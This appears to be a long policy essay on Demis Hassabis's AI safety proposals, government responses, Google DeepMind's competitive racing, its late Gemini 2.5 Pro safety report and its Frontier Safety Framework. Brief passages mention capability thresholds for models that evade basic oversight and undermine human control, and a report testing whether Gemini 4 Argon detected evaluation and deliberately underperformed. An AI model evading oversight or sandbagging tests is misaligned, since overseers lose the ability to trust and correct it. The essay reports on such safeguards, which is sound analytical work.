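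A federal agency would also have problems. Kahn reports that the head of the government's existing AI testing centre resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had dropped its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. An agency with the powers Amodei proposes and similar leadership problems might block models, or fail to block them, for political reasons. A body at arm's length from government, with salaries that could compete with the labs', might do the testing better, but it would still need legal backing. Bengio said he understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a precise roadmap to mandatory ones. Hassabis wrote only that formal rules "could quickly follow", and did not say when or who would decide.

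The plan's international reach is just as uncertain. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why China would heed an American standards body. Once the rules became mandatory, a Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to comply, and other countries might come to rely on the body's verdicts, as many do on the US Food and Drug Administration's. But anyone can download a model whose weights are published abroad. A model built for a government's own military could also endanger everyone, and as Kahn points out, that government would not care about access to the American market.

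### What governments did next

The White House took up the idea quickly. In July it was considering a FINRA-like watchdog, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), and officials later circulated a draft executive order to create one. By August the order had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

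President Trump and six companies, including Google, then signed an accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to give them legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the 31st, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

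This gives Hassabis outside scrutiny, but each company hires its own auditors, whereas he had proposed one body that would hold every lab to the same tests. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reasonably asks who will audit the auditors, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements. The accord is also voluntary, so it gives nobody the power to keep a failing model off the market.

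Interest in the international side of Hassabis's plans revived in Britain, which had declined to sign in Paris. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI systems and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He had spoken to Hassabis and Amodei two days earlier, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham wants developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check how they manage those risks. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, using standards that the AI Security Institute is drafting.

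Hassabis reposted the statement on 1 December, Beijing time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026) that he called human oversight and adaptable safety standards essential and said he looked forward to working with governments. He endorsed the aim but did not commit to any particular institution. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact there could supply the minimum agreement he had described to Fridman, if Burnham can get both countries to sign.

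## His warnings beside Google DeepMind's part in the race

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed it, but Hassabis, Altman and Amodei did not. Two months later Hassabis signed the extinction statement, which was less demanding.

Hassabis told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that the letter would not have helped because only the signatories would have stopped. He said that "you need the whole world to pause, including China", and asked who would have monitored it. He also thought a pause could make things worse. During a ten-year moratorium, chips and data centres would keep improving, so afterwards a gifted programmer at home might have as much computing power as a data centre has now. He said the race was already "insane",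 but at least it had only a few leading developers, who all knew each other.

The letter addressed part of this by calling for a verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. But it didn't explain how anyone would verify the pause, so Hassabis's question about monitoring was fair. His point about hardware was weaker, because chips would have improved only a little in six months. The pause would also have left Google room to catch up, since Google had no model as strong as GPT-4 and could have kept training until it had one.

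Google had declared a "code red" in late 2022, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. On 20 April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that building more capable AI safely meant solving very hard problems, and that they would need to work "with greater speed". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, expected the merger to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*). The merged lab's first big project was a series of powerful models that could handle images and sound as well as text, which Google launched in December 2023 as Gemini.

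Hassabis signed the extinction statement 40 days after the merger. Believing that a technology is dangerous is consistent with wanting to be among the first to build it. But Google's success also put pressure on its competitors. Nolan (2026) recounts in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that by late 2025 Gemini 3 had overtaken its rivals and OpenAI had declared its own code red.

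### The weapons pledge

In 2018, after staff protested a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

Google removed the list in February 2025 (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the new principles in a post, *Responsible AI*, that never mentions weapons. They wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", argued that democracies should lead it, and wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that supports national security. Google replaced the flat ban with its own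 case-by-case judgement of each project's benefits and risks, and said it would keep its work consistent with international law and human rights.

A serious argument for the change is that if democracies should lead in AI, it is hard to justify denying their armed forces the best of it. But Hassabis and Manyika cited competition as a reason to relax a safeguard. That is an example of what Hassabis warned about roughly a week later at the Paris summit, when he told Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe.

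In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. According to Nolan, more than 580 employees signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind's safety team over the deal. OpenAI, xAI and others signed similar agreements. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

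### The late safety report

In May 2024, Google and other developers agreed to the voluntary pledges in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. They promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. They also promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in the assessment.

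Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results, and within days opened it to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said that Google had already run safety tests but considered the release "experimental". She said Google would publish a model card, a document describing the model and its tests, when the model went into full production. Fortune (2025) then asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and Google did not answer.

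The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added 17 pages of detail. TIME reported that Google's evaluators had found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. Google had also used outside testers but did not name them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable and to name its outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute was among those that had checked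 Gemini 2.5. It then told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

Google's late report is easier to defend than its silence about government testing. The Seoul pledges set no deadline for publishing results, and PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* claims only that the late report violated the spirit of the pledge to assess risks. But Google had specifically promised to explain government testing, and it took five months to do so. OpenAI had also published the safety report for its Deep Research product 22 days late, and by the end of August xAI had published none for Grok 4.

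Nobody has shown that the delay hurt anyone, but for a month hundreds of millions of people could use the model while outsiders had to trust that it was safe. Google had not given the British institute the early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro that Hassabis would ask of every frontier developer in his July 2026 essay.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind also has a detailed safety policy, which it first published four days before the Seoul pledges and has since revised three times. The latest version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is built around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without added safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Google has set these levels for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, for large-scale manipulation, and for speeding up AI research. A model reaches the highest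 level for AI research if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

The 2026 version added lower levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Google therefore has thresholds for both dangers Hassabis describes, misuse and loss of control.

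Google tests each new frontier model before its first outside release. If the results cross an alert threshold, set somewhat below a critical level, staff assess how close the model is to that level and plan a response. Google promises not to release a model that has reached a critical level until an internal body has accepted the remaining risk. That body must see a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards are good enough. For models that could speed up AI research or evade oversight, the review also covers risky uses inside the company.

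Google counts any release outside the company as external, except low-risk ones such as those to a few trusted testers, so it could hardly exempt another release like Gemini 2.5 Pro's by calling it experimental. But Google promises only to do the assessment before release, not to publish it by then.

Google doesn't promise to stop training a dangerous model. It requires the safeguards for release and for risky internal use, but not for further development. Development can continue as long as Google considers the model's weights secure enough, and it may consider them secure enough because rivals protect similar models no better. At Seoul, it had promised not to *develop* systems whose risks it could not mitigate.

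What rivals release can also lower Google's bar for releasing a model. When Google judges the risk of misuse, it may take into account that an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already public, since its own release would then add little danger. This is sensible for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. At Stanford in June 2026, Hassabis expressed worry about this kind of "race to the bottom", according to McDowell (2026).

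Google wrote the framework, judges its own compliance and can change the rules. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, an AI policy research group, welcomed the new lower levels and tighter security but objected that Google does not specify who can block a deployment or when it would bring in outside experts. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. But Google still sets its own thresholds, and a court would struggle to enforce a phrase like "acceptable level".

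In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, gave Google DeepMind a C in its AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling the kind of AI they are trying to build. These grades predate the framework's 2026 version.

### Would stopping alone achieve anything?

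Hassabis defends taking part in the race by arguing that responsible developers have to be at the frontier to influence how AGI turns out, and that one company would achieve little by stopping.

Running a frontier lab does seem to bring influence. The White House and rival chief executives might have paid less attention to his July essay if he had not run one, although Hinton and Bengio have shaped the debate without doing so. But everyone can use the same argument. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly to keep Google from controlling AGI, and in 2021 some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic because they wanted to develop AI more safely. Each new lab founded to be the responsible one put more competitive pressure on the others.

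His claim about stopping alone is compatible with a conditional pause, in which a developer would halt only if all the others did too. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing. "I think so," he replied. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West was "no use unless the whole world agrees" on at least some minimum standards. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the exchange from a newsletter by Robert Wright, who pointed out that this was easy to say, since nobody expects the others to agree soon. Hassabis had set the same condition in 2023, but at Davos he did not repeat his warning that hardware would keep improving during a pause, which would apply even if everyone took part.

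A simple game shows how a developer could sincerely want a joint pause and still race. Suppose there are two developers, A and B, who rate the outcomes from 0 to 4:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both developers would most prefer to pause together. The worst outcome for either is to pause alone, because it loses its position and the danger remains. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A developer that thought the other had a 50% chance of pausing would therefore race, and the other might do the same, even though both would prefer a joint pause.

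More rivals make this harder. If A had five competitors and each was 90% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all five would pause would be 59%. In this game, inspections could solve the problem by making each developer confident that the others would pause. Inspections would not be enough if winning the race alone were worth 5. Each developer would then do better by racing whatever the other did, so stopping them would take penalties.

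Hassabis's answer at Davos suggests that he sees the situation as the game in the table. But real developers have more than two choices, and one is a short delay. Google could have held back Gemini 2.5 Pro for 22 days until its model card was ready. That would have put Google at a competitive disadvantage, since OpenAI released o3 the day the card appeared, but it would not have taken Google out of the race. So the argument that stopping alone is futile doesn't justify a late safety report.

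Anthropic tried a longer delay in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate supports Hassabis on timing, since one company's six-week wait would barely delay the danger. But Anthropic also gained six weeks to make its own model safer, which could matter a good deal if that model turned out to be one of the dangerous ones.

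A developer can also try to change its rivals' expectations. Google could publish a binding promise to pause if named rivals did the same under agreed inspections. Google would give up nothing unless they accepted, and they would have a firmer reason to expect a pause than a remark at Davos gives them. Or a developer could lobby for laws that apply to everyone. Hassabis has done this for his standards body, but in 2024 Google was among the companies that objected to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models.

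### From running the lab to chairing it

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and the development of Gemini, and reports to Pichai. Hassabis told staff that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture", according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Pichai said the new role would let Hassabis concentrate on shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis remains chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs.

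Many people outside the company saw a different reason for the change. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, and John Jumper had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) notes that Google did not attribute the change to late models. Three of the lab's engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, but a Google spokesperson disputed this. Hassabis wrote that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while", so the announcement may have changed less than it seemed.

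It does weaken his defence that being at the frontier gives him influence, though, because he now has to exercise that influence by advising the people who run the lab. He was still just as keen to win, and told staff that Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here".

Google soon sped up. On 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, but at first withheld it from the public (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach to the model's safety. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments against the framework's thresholds, independent outside testing, and a section on whether the model detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. Google published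 far more about Argon in its first month than it had about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Hassabis had argued against pausing unilaterally, but his argument never ruled out small delays like Argon's restricted launch, which did not stop Google from catching up.
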